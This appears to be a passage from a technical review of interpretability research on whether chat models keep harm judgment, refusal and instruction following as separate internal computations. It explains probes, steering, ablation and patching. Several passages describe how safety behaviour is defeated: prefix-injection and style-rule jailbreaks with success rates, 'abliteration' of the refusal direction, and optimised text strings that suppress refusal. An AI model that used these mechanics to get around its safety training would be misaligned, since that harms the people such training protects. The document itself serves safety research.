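# Whether language models represent instruction-following and harm judgment as separable internal decisions

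## The question and the tools used to study it

Chat models are language models that developers have trained further to answer users' requests. Part of that training teaches a model to do what a prompt asks, and part teaches it to decline requests for harmful content. Both parts adjust the same weights. Interpretability researchers, who study how neural networks arrive at their outputs, ask whether the two learned behaviors stay distinguishable inside the model or merge into one computation.

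Suppose a user asks for five false rumours about a classmate in a numbered list. The model has to work out what the user wants and in what form. Providing all of that is *instruction following*, and the part that concerns form (the count and the numbering) is *format compliance*. The model also has to decide whether the request is harmful. This internal assessment is its *harm judgment*, regardless of what it then does. It also has to decide whether to decline. *Refusal* refers to both the decision to decline and the text that expresses it.

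Instruction-following and harm judgment can vary separately in a model's behaviour. A model may write the rumours, refuse a harmless request (*over-refusal*), or ignore the numbering while complying with everything else. It could also refuse in a numbered list. But behaviour alone does not show how many computations produce it.

### Competing objectives

The question grew out of work on jailbreaks, which are prompts or prefixes that get a model to comply with a request it would normally refuse. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, proposed that many jailbreaks exploit *competing objectives*. Developers train a model to predict text, follow instructions and be safe, and a prompt can force the model to choose between these objectives. One class of attack asks the model to begin its response with an agreeable phrase. The instruction is harmless by itself, but once the model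 has written the phrase, a refusal is unlikely to follow. Another class imposes style rules that forbid the usual wording of a refusal.

Wei and colleagues tried both on 32 harmful requests. GPT-4 complied with 22% of them when given the opening phrase, compared with 6% when a neutral greeting replaced it. With the style rules, it complied with 25%, but with none when the researchers inverted the rules. So the content of the instruction matters, as the hypothesis predicts. The effects were weaker on Claude v1.3, which complied with 16% of requests under the style rules and none with the opening phrase. The paper also proposes a second failure that does not require competing objectives. In *mismatched generalization*, safety training covers fewer kinds of input than general training does, so a model might, for example, answer an encoded request without any safety behaviour.

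This is a hypothesis about training, supported by the models' behaviour. Wei and colleagues had no access to the internals of either model, and they describe their evidence as "indirect confirmation". Objectives that compete during training need not leave separate parts in the finished model. Training could combine them into one score for how acceptable an answer would be, which the format instruction raises and the harmful content lowers. It could also build separate computations whose results are combined only when the model chooses the first word. Either arrangement would produce the attack results, and only examining the internals can tell them apart.

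### Inside a chat model

A language model splits text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each into a vector, a list of numbers that is often thousands long. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. As Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe it, each layer adds something to a token's vector and leaves the earlier contents in the sum. This running total is the *residual stream*. Two kinds of component do the adding. *Attention heads* gather information from the current and earlier tokens and write it into the current token's stream. *MLPs*, also known as feed-forward blocks, transform the vector at one position without looking at any other. If x_i is the vector for token i on entering a layer, the layer computes

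x̃_i = x_i + Attention(x_1, …, x_i)

x_i (next layer) = x̃_i + MLP(x̃_i)

After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into a probability for every possible next token. Researchers call the intermediate vectors *activations*.

Chat models use a template of marker tokens that open and close the user's turn and open the model's turn. The *last instruction token* is the final token of the request itself, and the *post-instruction tokens* are the template markers between the request and the first word of the answer. Each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so these are the first positions that can hold information about the whole request. In *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues observed that a model may stop refusing a harmful request when they delete the closing marker. The model picks the first token of its answer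 at the last marker. In the rumour example, following the format favours "1" there, and refusing favours something like "Sorry".

### Finding a direction

Much of the evidence rests on one simple calculation, the *difference in means*. Researchers take two groups of prompts, A and B, record the activation h(x) for each prompt x at a chosen layer and token, and subtract one average from the other:

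r = (1/|A|) Σ_{x in A} h(x) − (1/|B|) Σ_{x in B} h(x)

The result is a *direction*, a line in the space of activations along which the two groups differ. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) used 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions to compute r at every layer and every post-instruction token. They then kept the candidate that best switched refusal on and off in held-out prompts while changing little else. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026), a study of prompts that demand a single-letter answer, applies the same formula but groups prompts by whether the model refused them instead of whether they were harmful.

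A two-dimensional example shows why the labels matter. Suppose the first coordinate records harm and the second records refusal. If a researcher collects only the ordinary cases, which are harmful prompts that the model refuses, at (1,1), and harmless prompts that it accepts, at (0,0), the difference in means is (1,1), which mixes harm and refusal equally. The researcher can't separate the two using these data because they always occur together. Separating them requires adding the unusual cases, which are harmful prompts that the model accepts, at (1,0), and harmless prompts that it refuses, at (0,1).

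| Prompts | Position | Score along the mixed direction |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, refused | (1,1) | 1.41 |
| Harmful, accepted | (1,0) | 0.71 |
| Harmless, refused | (0,1) | 0.71 |
| Harmless, accepted | (0,0) | 0 |

The mixed direction gives the two unusual groups the same score, although they are opposites. When all four groups are included, the average harmful prompt is at (1, 0.5) and the average harmless prompt is at (0, 0.5). Subtracting the harmless average from the harmful one gives a harm direction of (1, 0). Subtracting the average accepted prompt from the average refused prompt gives (0, 1).

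This works because the groups are equal in size. If the model refused 90% of the harmful prompts and 10% of the harmless ones, the harm direction would be (1, 0.8), and most of the confusion would return. Zhao and colleagues based their study of real models on these four groups.

### Reading and intervening

A *probe* is a simple classifier that researchers train to predict a property, such as harmfulness, from a model's activations. A successful probe shows that the activations contain information about that property. To learn whether the information affects the model's behavior, researchers have to change it.

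*Steering* adds a multiple of a direction to the activations, h' = h + αr, where α sets the strength. *Projection removal* erases whatever the activation holds along a direction:

h' = h − (r·h)r

Here r is a vector of length one, and the dot product r·h measures how far h extends along it. In the toy model, removing (0,1) from a refused harmful prompt moves it from (1,1) to (1,0), which eliminates the refusal but leaves the harm reading unchanged. Removing the mixed direction moves the same prompt to (0,0), the same point as an accepted harmless prompt. Refusal would disappear in both experiments, so an observer who looked only at refusals could not tell whether harm judgment had disappeared too.

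Projection removal is a form of *ablation*, which means removing a direction or switching off a component to see what is lost. An ablation may disrupt a model just because the change is large, so careful studies also run a *matched random control*, which repeats the ablation with a random direction of equal size or an equal number of randomly chosen components.

*Activation patching* replaces activations in one run of a model with activations from another. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes the procedure. A researcher picks two prompts that differ in one respect, runs the source prompt and saves its activations. The researcher then runs the destination prompt while overwriting one chosen activation with the saved one. If the output moves towards the source prompt's output, that activation carried some of the difference between the prompts.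 For the classmate request, one useful pair would differ only in whether the prompt asks for rumours or compliments, and another only in whether it asks for a numbered list or a paragraph.

Patching finds only what responds to the difference between the two prompts, so the choice of prompts limits the conclusion. An experiment that varies harm and holds the format constant cannot locate format compliance.

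Copying an activation from a run that shows the behaviour into a run that lacks it tests whether the activation is *sufficient* to restore the behaviour. Copying in the other direction tests whether it is *necessary*. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate the difference with logic gates. If an output needs both A and B, breaking either one removes the output, but restoring only one doesn't bring it back. If either A or B is enough, restoring one brings the output back, but breaking only one has no effect. Real models contain the second arrangement, in the form of "backup" heads that become active when researchers disable another head. In one case the backup compensated for about 70% of the lost effect, so an ablation can badly understate what a component normally contributes.

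### Four senses of "separable"

Researchers may mean several things when they say that harm judgment is separate from refusal, or that instruction following is separate from either.

1. *Separate reading.* A probe can tell harmful from harmless prompts among those with the same refusal outcome, and refused from accepted prompts among those that are equally harmful.
2. *Different directions.* The two properties vary along different lines. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.
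3. *Independent change.* One intervention alters harm judgment and leaves refusal alone, and another does the opposite. Neuropsychologists call this pattern a double dissociation.
4. *Different components.* Different heads, MLPs or weights compute the two.

None of these guarantees the next. For example, a model could make harm and refusal separately readable without giving them different directions, by storing both on one line and adding 2 for harm and 1 for refusal. The four groups would then sit at 0, 1, 2 and 3, and anyone who knew the code could recover both properties exactly. A probe that makes a single cut would find harm and miss refusal. Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, found a code of this kind in small recurrent networks, which process a sequence one item at a time. The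 networks had to repeat up to nine symbols, and those with 48 or 64 units stored each symbol at its own order of magnitude. Interventions that assumed this code succeeded 83% and 87% of the time, while those that assumed a separate subspace for each position almost never did. Larger networks did learn separate subspaces, so the result shows that such codes are possible but gives little reason to expect them in a chat model.

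A more common problem is that a property can be readable from a model's activations but may play no part in its output. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) examined a probe for truth in a model instructed to answer falsely. They broke the activations into thousands of smaller features and ranked these twice, by their weight in the probe and by their influence on the model's answer. The top features in the two rankings overlapped by only about 12%. Removing features that ranked high on both flipped 13 to 27% of answers. Removing an equal number that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%.

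Depth in the network can produce the same gap. *Encoded Early, Used Late* (2026) reports that a conversation partner's expertise was easiest to read at layer 8 of one model, but changing it there had no effect, and it began to influence the output only near layer 36. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) describes the opposite case in image models, where patching certain activations flipped the answer to a counting task although probes recovered little from them. None of these three studies concerns harm or refusal, but probes for either are open to the same doubt.

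Changing one direction can affect another, even if the two are perpendicular. Removing one leaves the other untouched at that point in the network, but later layers are non-linear and can mix them again. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) constructed two perpendicular directions that both control refusal, and found that removing either one weakened the other in later layers. They therefore defined a stricter standard, *representational independence*, which requires that removing either direction leave the activations' cosine similarity with the other unchanged at every layer examined.

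*Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) applies the same reasoning to refusals of harmful requests and refusals of questions about the model itself. The directions for these two kinds of refusal are about 75 degrees apart in a Gemma model, but the paper uses interventions, not the angle, as evidence that they have distinct roles. Both papers compare one kind of refusal with another, so neither provides direct evidence about harm judgment or format compliance.

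If harm judgment normally causes refusal, making the model judge a request as more harmful would trigger a refusal even if entirely different components handled the two steps. The steps would then fail a strict test of whether each can change without the other. A researcher can still look for the one-way effect this predicts, in which changing refusal leaves harm judgment unchanged.

Being able to change two behaviors independently does not prove that different components produce them. In neuropsychology, researchers long inferred separate mental modules from patients with opposite deficits, a pattern called a double dissociation. *Commentary on Thomas* describes a 1995 simulation by Plaut in which one network learned to read both concrete and abstract words. Damage to one set of connections hurt abstract words more, and damage to another set hurt concrete words more, although neither set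 was dedicated to either kind of word. *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* attributes apparent double dissociations in a single-mechanism network to ordinary variation in the network's performance.

The same caution applies when researchers delete weights from a language model. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) removed a tiny set of weights from a model. They state that their results show only that these weights are necessary for writing harmful text, not that they are sufficient, because the model collapses when all the other weights are deleted.

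Different components can also affect the same output. A head that responds to "as a numbered list" and a head that responds to harmful content may have nothing in common except that both change the probability of the first token. Instruction following and safety would then compete, much as Wei and colleagues proposed, even though the model had computed them separately up to that point.

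## Where harm and refusal can be read in the activations

Zhao and colleagues ran the four-group comparison on models from three open families, Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2. All four groups consisted of plain requests with no jailbreak wording, including the harmful prompts that a model accepted and the harmless ones that it refused.

### Four groups of prompts at two tokens

The researchers recorded activations at the last instruction token and the last post-instruction token. In the request for rumours, these might be the word "list" and the template marker just before the answer. Any difference between the activations comes from what the model computes over the few template tokens in between.

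At each position they took the two ordinary groups, refused harmful prompts (RH) and accepted harmless prompts (AH), as reference clusters. They then checked which cluster each exception lay closer to. One version of the score uses cosine similarity, where μ stands for the cluster:

s(h) = cos(h, μ_RH) − cos(h, μ_AH)

A positive score means that a prompt's activations are closer to the cluster of refused harmful prompts. If activations group by harm, harmful prompts that the model accepted should score high and harmless prompts that it refused should score low. If they group by whether the model refused, the reverse should be true.

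Zhao and colleagues found both patterns, at different tokens. At the last instruction token, accepted harmful prompts clustered with other harmful prompts, and refused harmless prompts clustered with other harmless ones. At the final template token, both kinds of exception clustered by whether the model had accepted or refused them. Zhao and colleagues also examined the remaining template tokens and the few tokens before them, but only at the last instruction token did both kinds of exception cluster by harmfulness in every model.

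The clustering score shows which property moves the activations more at each token, but a weaker trace of the other may also be present. The score therefore can't show that the model stores harm at one token and refusal at the other. In the toy model with one coordinate for harm and one for refusal, if harm counts for 3 units and refusal for 1, refused harmful prompts are at (3,1) and accepted harmless prompts are at (0,0). An accepted harmful prompt at (3,0) is 1 unit from the harmful cluster and 3 from the harmless one, so the grouping follows harm, even though refusal can still be read from the second coordinate.

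Zhao and colleagues raise a different objection to their own result. The activations at the template token might also group by harmfulness, with the exceptions being prompts the model has misjudged. It would accept some harmful prompts because it takes them for harmless, and refuse some harmless ones because it takes them for harmful. The activations at the last instruction token are evidence against the simplest form of this idea, since they place the same exceptions in the correct group. But a model could revise its assessment over the next few tokens and produce the same clustering data. To answer the objection, Zhao and colleagues rely on a steering experiment in which they ask the model directly whether a prompt could cause harm.

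Other measurements are consistent with harm and refusal being distinct properties. Zhao and colleagues found that the cosine similarity between the harm and refusal directions in Llama 2 is only about 0.1. They also found that harm directions vary more across risk categories than refusal directions do, which is roughly what one would expect if a model recognises many kinds of harm but has one main way of refusing.

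Each model needs its own set of exceptions because even models trained almost identically fail on different prompts. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) gave identical safety training to small models that had been pretrained on the same data with different random seeds. Across about 3,200 jailbreak prompts, the rates at which two such models failed to refuse correlated at 0.81, compared with 0.98 for two copies of a single pretraining run. The study used jailbreaks rather than plain requests, but it suggests that the membership of the exceptional groups depends partly on chance in a single training run. Clustering results from a handful of released models could reflect some of that chance variation.

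### The same measurement in six languages

*Decided Upstream, Written Late* (Kompella and Mahajan, 2026) looks for representations of harm and refusal in Sarvam-30B, an open model for English and the major Indian languages. Sarvam-30B is a *mixture-of-experts* model, which means each token passes through only a few of its specialised MLPs (6 of 128). It is also a reasoning model, so it writes out a chain of thought before it answers. Models of this kind often refuse a request in English but comply with the same request in a language with less training data. Kompella and Mahajan wanted to know whether the model fails to detect the harm in those languages or detects it and answers anyway.

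One study used 100 harmful prompts, each matched with a harmless one, and translated them into Hindi, Bengali, Punjabi, Tamil and Malayalam. It computed a harm direction from the prompts for every language and layer. It also computed a refusal direction by comparing refused and answered requests at the point where the model gives its decision.

Harm was readable in the middle of the network, in much the same way in every language. At layer 11 of 19, the harm directions of any two Indian languages had a cosine similarity of about 0.95, and those of English and an Indian language about 0.90. A probe for the language of the prompt was 99.6% accurate near the input but only 40% accurate at layer 11, compared with 17% for guessing. So the harm directions converge at a depth where the model has discarded much of the difference between the languages.

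The change that accompanies refusal looks quite different. With the languages pooled, its cosine with the harm direction did not exceed 0.10 at any layer, although the separate figures at layer 11 ranged from 0.04 in English to 0.15 in Tamil. Its length also grew from 2.2 at layer 4 to 13.7 at layer 11 and 81.7 at the last layer.

Kompella and Mahajan conclude that the model detects harm early and writes the refusal late, along another direction. The growth in length is weaker support for this than it seems, because activations tend to get longer with depth whatever the model is doing, and the paper describes the last layer as an outlier in length. The claim that detection is shared across languages also needs qualifying, because the English harm direction was 37.4 units long, compared with 22 to 25 for the other languages, and the English probe was about 7 percentage points more accurate.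 The model may therefore refuse more reliably in English in part because it detects harm more strongly in English. The study also covers only one reasoning model, so the late refusal might partly result from the chain of thought that comes before it.

### What a low cosine means

Both studies treat a cosine near 0.1 between the harm and refusal directions as a sign that the two are distinct. Whether 0.1 is low depends on the typical cosine between unrelated directions.

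Whether the cosine between two directions is larger than chance depends on how many dimensions the activations occupy. In d dimensions, two random directions have a typical absolute cosine of about √(2/(πd)). For OLMo-3-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI with 4,096 dimensions, that is 0.012. A cosine of 0.10 would be about eight times as large, suggesting that the two directions are related. But activations don't spread evenly over all 4,096 dimensions. If they occupy only 15, the typical cosine rises to 0.21, and 0.10 is unremarkable.

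Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, measured how many dimensions the activations really use at the control token where the template hands over to the model's answer. The measure is the *participation ratio*:

PR = (Σ λ_i)² / Σ λ_i²

Each λ_i is the variance of the activations along one principal axis. If ten axes have equal variance and the rest have none, the ratio is 10. If the only nonzero variances are 8, 1 and 1, the ratio is 100/66, or about 1.5, because most of the variance is along one axis.

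At the control token, the ratio was between about 8 and 15 in all four models tested. At tokens inside the request, it was above 30 in the three models with a comparable measurement. Some of the narrowing is probably trivial, because the control token is the same in every prompt, while the words in the request vary. Still, any comparison of directions at the control token takes place in a small space.

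Reblitz-Richardson then compared two directions at this token. One separates requests the model refuses from requests it accepts. The other separates cases where the model is about to approve of an action from cases where it is about to disapprove. This second direction concerns moral judgment of a described situation, which is related to harm judgment but distinct from it. For each model he also calculated a *null value*, the 95th percentile for comparisons between random directions drawn to match the model's own pattern of variance.

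| Model | Effective dimensions at the control token | Cosine of refusal and moral judgment | Null value |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B | 14.7 | 0.10 | 0.41 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.2 | 0.08 | 0.51 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.6 | 0.32 | 0.42 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 12.8 | not reported | not reported |

All three cosines are below their null values. The gap is wide for OLMo and Llama. For Qwen it is only 0.10, and both the cosine and its null value shift when the activations are rescaled, so Reblitz-Richardson does not group Qwen with the other two.

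A cosine below the null value means that the test found no link between the directions. The paper also describes the OLMo and Llama results as "active separation", as though training had pushed the directions apart. That seems too strong, because the results fit unrelated directions equally well. In a space of 15 equal dimensions, about three in ten pairs of random directions would have a cosine of 0.10 or less. In ten dimensions, about two in ten pairs would have a cosine of 0.08 or less.

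Narrow spaces can also make another common test unreliable, one that measures how much of a direction lies within the span of related directions. In *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (2026), Reblitz-Richardson tried this test on a case that should pass. He built moral directions from three datasets and measured how much of each lay within the span of the other two. At OLMo's control token, the results were between 0.40 and 0.47, below the null value of 0.557 for random directions. The test failed to detect a relationship known to exist, so a low score for refusal at that token would not have shown that refusal is unrelated to morality.

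High cosines can be just as misleading. At positions other than the control token, a single dimension accounted for 59% of the variance in Qwen's activations and 32% in Llama's. Nearly any two directions computed from such data align along the dominant dimension. The null value for cosines in Qwen was 0.995, too high for a real relationship to stand out. Dividing each dimension by its standard deviation fixes most of this problem, and in Qwen it raised the participation ratio from 1.0 to 39.

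The choice of token and prompts matters even more. Reblitz-Richardson reports three cosines between harm and refusal directions in GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI. The cosine was 0.977 when he took both directions at the instruction token, 0.49 when he measured refusal within the chain of thought, and 0.16 between harm at the instruction token and refusal further downstream. The 0.977 figure is nearly meaningless because he computed both directions from overlapping sets of prompts, much as in the toy example where every harmful prompt was also refused. The 0.16 figure agrees with the clustering result, but it compares directions from different positions, and a model may represent one property differently at different tokens. The cosines for Llama 2 and Sarvam-30B have the same weakness.

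### What else a probe may be reading

All of this assumes that the harm direction is related to harm. A direction or probe captures whatever distinguishes the two sets of prompts used to produce it, and that may be something other than harm, because harmful and harmless prompts usually come from different collections, written by different people for different purposes.

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained probes to detect harmful requests in Gemma, Llama and Qwen models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. The probes used activations at the last token, mostly from the last layer. Their accuracy was above 98% when the test prompts came from the same collections as the training prompts, but dropped sharply on new collections. One probe on the 70-billion-parameter Llama model scored 99.4% on prompts from its training collections but detected fewer than 1% of the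 harmful prompts in two standard benchmarks.

The probe was wrong on almost every new prompt, which is worse than guessing, so it must have learned some feature that predicts the wrong label on those prompts. That feature could plausibly be grammar. The probe's harmful training examples came from a collection of forbidden questions, and its harmless ones from a set of instructions. If it had learned to tell questions from commands, it would label a harmful command harmless.

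Wang and colleagues tested for surface cues in several ways. A simple classifier that counts words and short phrases, with no access to the model, reached accuracies between 84% and 100% on the original collections. The researchers then rewrote harmful prompts to make them harmless while keeping the sentence structure, turning a question about making a bomb into one about making bread. The probes still labelled 63% to 92% of the rewritten prompts harmful. When the researchers paraphrased the same harmless content to remove the characteristic phrasing, the probes classified 83% to 100% of it correctly. The probes also wrongly flagged between 40% and 80% of harmless requests that contain alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process.

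These results count against the probes, but they are weaker evidence about the models. A probe learns the easiest feature that separates its training data, and the same activations may also contain a subtler one. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) gives an example of both. The study examines whether Llama-3.1-8B can tell a test from ordinary use, so it bears on harm only by analogy. Devbunova first trained a probe in the usual way, with benchmark questions as tests and everyday chat requests as ordinary use, then rewrote everyday requests into benchmark layouts such as multiple choice. The probe labelled 94.5% of the rewritten requests as tests. Rewriting requests in an academic tone had almost no effect, so the probe was responding to layout.

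Devbunova then added the missing combinations to the training data, as Zhao and colleagues did for harm and refusal. Trained on all four combinations, the probe mislabelled only 7.2% of the rewritten requests and recognised every conversational test item. This suggests that the information was already in the activations. However, all the conversational test items came from one dataset, and a language model had produced all the rewritten requests, so the improved probe may have learned to recognise those sources.

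The experiment is also relevant to the less studied side of the question. A prompt's layout is so easy to read from the activations at its last token that it can obscure another property. But a multiple-choice layout is different from an instruction to answer with a single letter, and Devbunova did not examine how the model decides on the form of its answer.

A related objection is that the refusal direction tracks the grammatical type of a sentence and has little to do with danger. Refusals tend to describe the speaker ("I can't help with that"), while helpful answers describe the task. A direction built by contrasting the two could therefore separate types of sentence and give harmful and harmless commands almost the same score. To test this, one can score a command and a statement about a dangerous subject, then a command and a statement about a safe one. If the score changes more with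 grammar than with danger, the direction is a poor measure of danger. Building the direction only from commands removes the grammatical contrast from the average, but the resulting direction may still react to grammar when applied to statements.

This is a sound objection to reading harm from the refusal direction, and the clustering experiment supports it. The model could still represent harm elsewhere, and the direction could still control refusal, since it can do that without tracking harm.

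The clustering result at the last instruction token is more exposed to these problems than the result at the template token. If the accepted harmful prompts came from the same collections as the refused ones, they would share phrasing as well as harmfulness, and a grouping by phrasing would look the same as a grouping by harm. At the template token, the exceptions cluster with prompts of the opposite kind, which shared phrasing can't explain. The last instruction token also varies between prompts, while the template token is always the same, and the residual stream at each position starts from the token's own vector. If harmful prompts more often end in a noun and harmless ones in a full stop, some of that difference will end up in the harm direction.

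In Sarvam-30B, the harm direction stayed nearly the same across languages written in several scripts, which would not happen if the probe relied on particular strings of letters. Each harmful prompt was also paired with a matched harmless prompt, which limits differences in phrasing. The probe could still rely on the meaning of alarming words, since translation preserves it. To rule that out, researchers would need to test harmless prompts full of alarming words and harmful prompts with none, in every language.

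### Readable, but perhaps not used

Even without these confounds, such readings only show where information is located, not whether it controls the model's behavior. In Sarvam-30B, the refusal direction cleanly separates refused from answered requests, yet when Kompella and Mahajan added it to the activations, the model refused in at most one of five attempts. This failure could not have been predicted from the readings alone, though five attempts are few and adding the direction elsewhere might have worked better.

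Refusal can depend on harm even when the cosine between their directions is near zero, because attention heads can read a signal along one direction at the instruction token and write their result along another at the control token. Reblitz-Richardson makes this point about moral content, which projects only weakly onto the narrow space at OLMo's control token but could still influence the decision through the heads that write there.

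## Steering and ablating the harm and refusal directions

Later intervention experiments on refusal followed the approach of Arditi and colleagues, who computed refusal directions from harmful and harmless prompts in 13 open chat models of up to 72 billion parameters. When they projected a model's direction out of the residual stream at every layer and token, the model answered harmful requests it had previously refused. Adding the direction at a single layer made the model refuse harmless requests.

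The direction therefore controls refusal, at least in these models, but it is less clear what the direction represents. The models refused most of the harmful prompts and almost none of the harmless ones, so the direction could mix harm and refusal, like the one in the toy model. Removing it could then erase the harm judgment along with the refusal.

There is some evidence that a model's harm judgment survives "abliteration", the popular name for deleting its refusal direction. Arditi and colleagues took their activations from the template tokens, where the clustering results suggest that the model's decision matters more than the prompt's harmfulness. Llorente-Saguer (2026) also used 100 examples to recover a harm direction that survives abliteration. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026), which describes this result, adds that the direction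 varied with how activations were pooled. Changing the harm direction and observing the effect is a stronger test.

### Asking the model about harm

When Zhao and colleagues took a harm direction from the last instruction token and added it to harmless requests, Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 refused them. Adding the refusal direction had the same effect, so refusal rates alone couldn't distinguish the two. They therefore designed a *reply inversion task*, in which harm and refusal call for different words:

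1. Take a request, such as one for a cake recipe, and append the question "Could this user prompt cause harm?" Tell the model to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise.
2. Check the answer without steering. It should be "No" for the cake and "Certainly" for a request about making a bomb.
3. Add or subtract one of the directions and see whether the answer changes.

A harmful request normally makes a negative word such as "Sorry" more likely, but here it makes an affirmative word more likely. The table gives the usual outcomes.

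| Steering | Plain harmless request | Harm question about a harmless request | Harm question about a harmful request |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Answers | "No" | "Certainly" |
| Harm direction added | Refuses | "Certainly" | – |
| Harm direction subtracted | – | – | "No" |
| Refusal direction added | Refuses | "No" | "No" |

The harm direction produces a refusal in one setting and an affirmative answer in the other, so it can't simply be promoting negative or positive words. Its effect depends on the question, as we would expect if it changes the model's harm judgment and later computation uses that judgment.

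The results for the refusal direction are harder to interpret. "No" is already the correct answer for the cake request, so getting that answer doesn't show whether the direction had any effect. For the bomb request, steering with the direction changes the answer from "Certainly" to "No". Taken at face value, this means the model now classifies the request as harmless, even though the same direction makes it more likely to refuse. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the direction triggers words that express refusal, such as "No" in this case.

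That explanation fits both columns. It also counts against the idea that the refusal direction raises the model's harm judgment, since that would have favoured "Certainly". The same result answers the objection that activations at the template token might reflect a mistaken judgment of harm. If they did, adding a direction from that token should make the model call a harmless request harmful, and it does not. The effect therefore runs only from harm to refusal, as it would if the model first judged harm and then used that judgment to decide whether to refuse.

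If a direction can change the answer just by making the word "No" more likely, the answer isn't a reliable measure of harm judgment. Similarly, the refusal direction may control the words that usually begin a refusal rather than a more general decision to decline. Replacing "Certainly" and "No" with two neutral labels would help distinguish effects on particular words from effects on the model's judgment or decision.

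The evidence is also less consistent in newer models. Reblitz-Richardson reports that steering along a harm direction flipped 33% of replies in Qwen2.5-14B and 23% in Llama-3.1-8B. When he repeated the Llama experiment with steering vectors of matched length and a random direction as a control, the harm direction flipped no replies and pushed them slightly towards "safe", the opposite of the expected effect. He bases his causal claim on the Qwen result alone.

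Steering strength probably accounts for some of this confusion. An earlier test with the raw difference in means found no effect, which Reblitz-Richardson attributes to the size of the vector. A small vector may do nothing, while a large one may change answers by disrupting the model, whatever its direction. Neither of his models is among the three that Zhao and colleagues tested, so the Llama failure doesn't overturn their result, but it casts doubt on whether the same method works on every model.

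Even in Qwen, two thirds of the replies stayed the same. One possible reason is that there is no single harm direction. *harmfulness directions in olmo*, an analysis of the open OLMo models, finds that subcategories of harm do not converge on one direction but share a structured space. A direction averaged over many kinds of harm might then only roughly match the kind that matters for a given request. This could explain a weak effect, but not an effect opposite to the expected one.

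### Several directions for refusal

Refusal may not have a single direction either. Wollschläger and colleagues looked for refusal directions in Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models without averaging activations. They started with a random vector and adjusted it by gradient descent to meet three conditions:

- Removing the vector should make the model answer harmful requests.
- Adding it should make the model refuse harmless ones.
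- Removing it should leave answers to harmless requests unchanged.

The new directions worked about as well as the difference-in-means direction when removed, and better on average when subtracted. Removing them also lowered scores less on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods. Gemma 2 9B scored 61.1 normally, 52.8 without the difference-in-means direction and 56.7 without the new one. Across models, the drop was 40% smaller on average with the new directions. The difference-in-means direction therefore seems to carry something besides refusal, though this test doesn't show whether any of it is harm judgment.

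Wollschläger and colleagues then searched for sets of perpendicular directions in which every mixture with no negative weights also controls refusal. They call the set of these mixtures a *concept cone*. In two dimensions, it is the wedge between two perpendicular arrows. They tested each cone by sampling 256 directions from it, and found cones of up to five dimensions in every model they studied. As the number of dimensions grew, the weakest directions in a cone became less effective, especially in smaller models.

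A single refusal mechanism could produce a cone of refusal directions. Suppose refusal depends on one direction r, and a perpendicular direction u has no effect on it. The directions (r + u)/√2 and (r − u)/√2 are perpendicular to each other, but both contain some of r. Adding either one, or any mixture of the two with positive weights, therefore promotes refusal. Removing one from an activation that lies along r would remove half of the refusal signal, which might be enough to make the model answer.

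A later layer can make perpendicular directions affect each other. For example, suppose an activation has three coordinates, where the first two, x₁ and x₂, correspond to refusal directions and the third stands for everything else. Suppose the next layer adds max(0, x₁ − 1) to x₂.

| Run | First layer | Cosine with second direction | Next layer | Cosine with second direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
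| Normal | (2, 1, 10) | 0.10 | (2, 2, 10) | 0.19 |
| First direction removed | (0, 1, 10) | 0.10 | (0, 1, 10) | 0.10 |

Removing the first direction barely changes the cosine with the second direction at the first layer, but halves it at the next. The effect also depends on the prompt, because if the first coordinate had started at 1, the next layer would have added nothing in either run and the two directions would have looked independent.

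Representational independence excludes this kind of interaction. Wollschläger and colleagues penalized it in their search by comparing the cosines at the last token of harmful prompts with and without each ablation. They still found several refusal directions that were nearly independent of the difference-in-means direction and of one another. Removing any of them produced more harmful answers than removing a random vector, although the effect shrank with each further direction they found.

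In Gemma 2 2B, ablating more independent directions together worked better, and ablating four or more beat ablating the difference-in-means direction. Ablating several difference-in-means directions from different layers brought no such gain. The researchers also optimised strings of text to suppress one of the independent directions when appended to a prompt. With these strings, the model complied 36% of the time, about as often as when they ablated that direction, so input text can suppress the direction without any intervention on the model's internals.

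This is good evidence that more than one signal contributes to refusal, but it is less clear that the signals have different meanings. Wollschläger and colleagues trained all the directions towards the same target answers, which they had produced by steering with the difference-in-means direction. They acknowledge that this may limit how distinct the mechanisms are. They did not train any of the directions to represent harm, so the experiment compares refusal directions only with each other.

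Reblitz-Richardson's ablations come closer to testing refusal against judgment. In OLMo-3-7B, ablating the refusal direction reduced the refusal rate from 25% to zero and left accuracy on moral judgments almost unchanged, at 0.73 compared with 0.75. In Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy fell from 0.75 to 0.60, while random ablations left it at about 0.75. The loss also grew with the strength of the ablation. The cosine between the refusal and moral-judgment directions is near 0.1 in both models, yet only in OLMo could refusal be removed without a large loss of accuracy. The test concerns moral judgment rather than harm judgment, but it is a good reason not to infer independence from a low cosine.

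### One control knob

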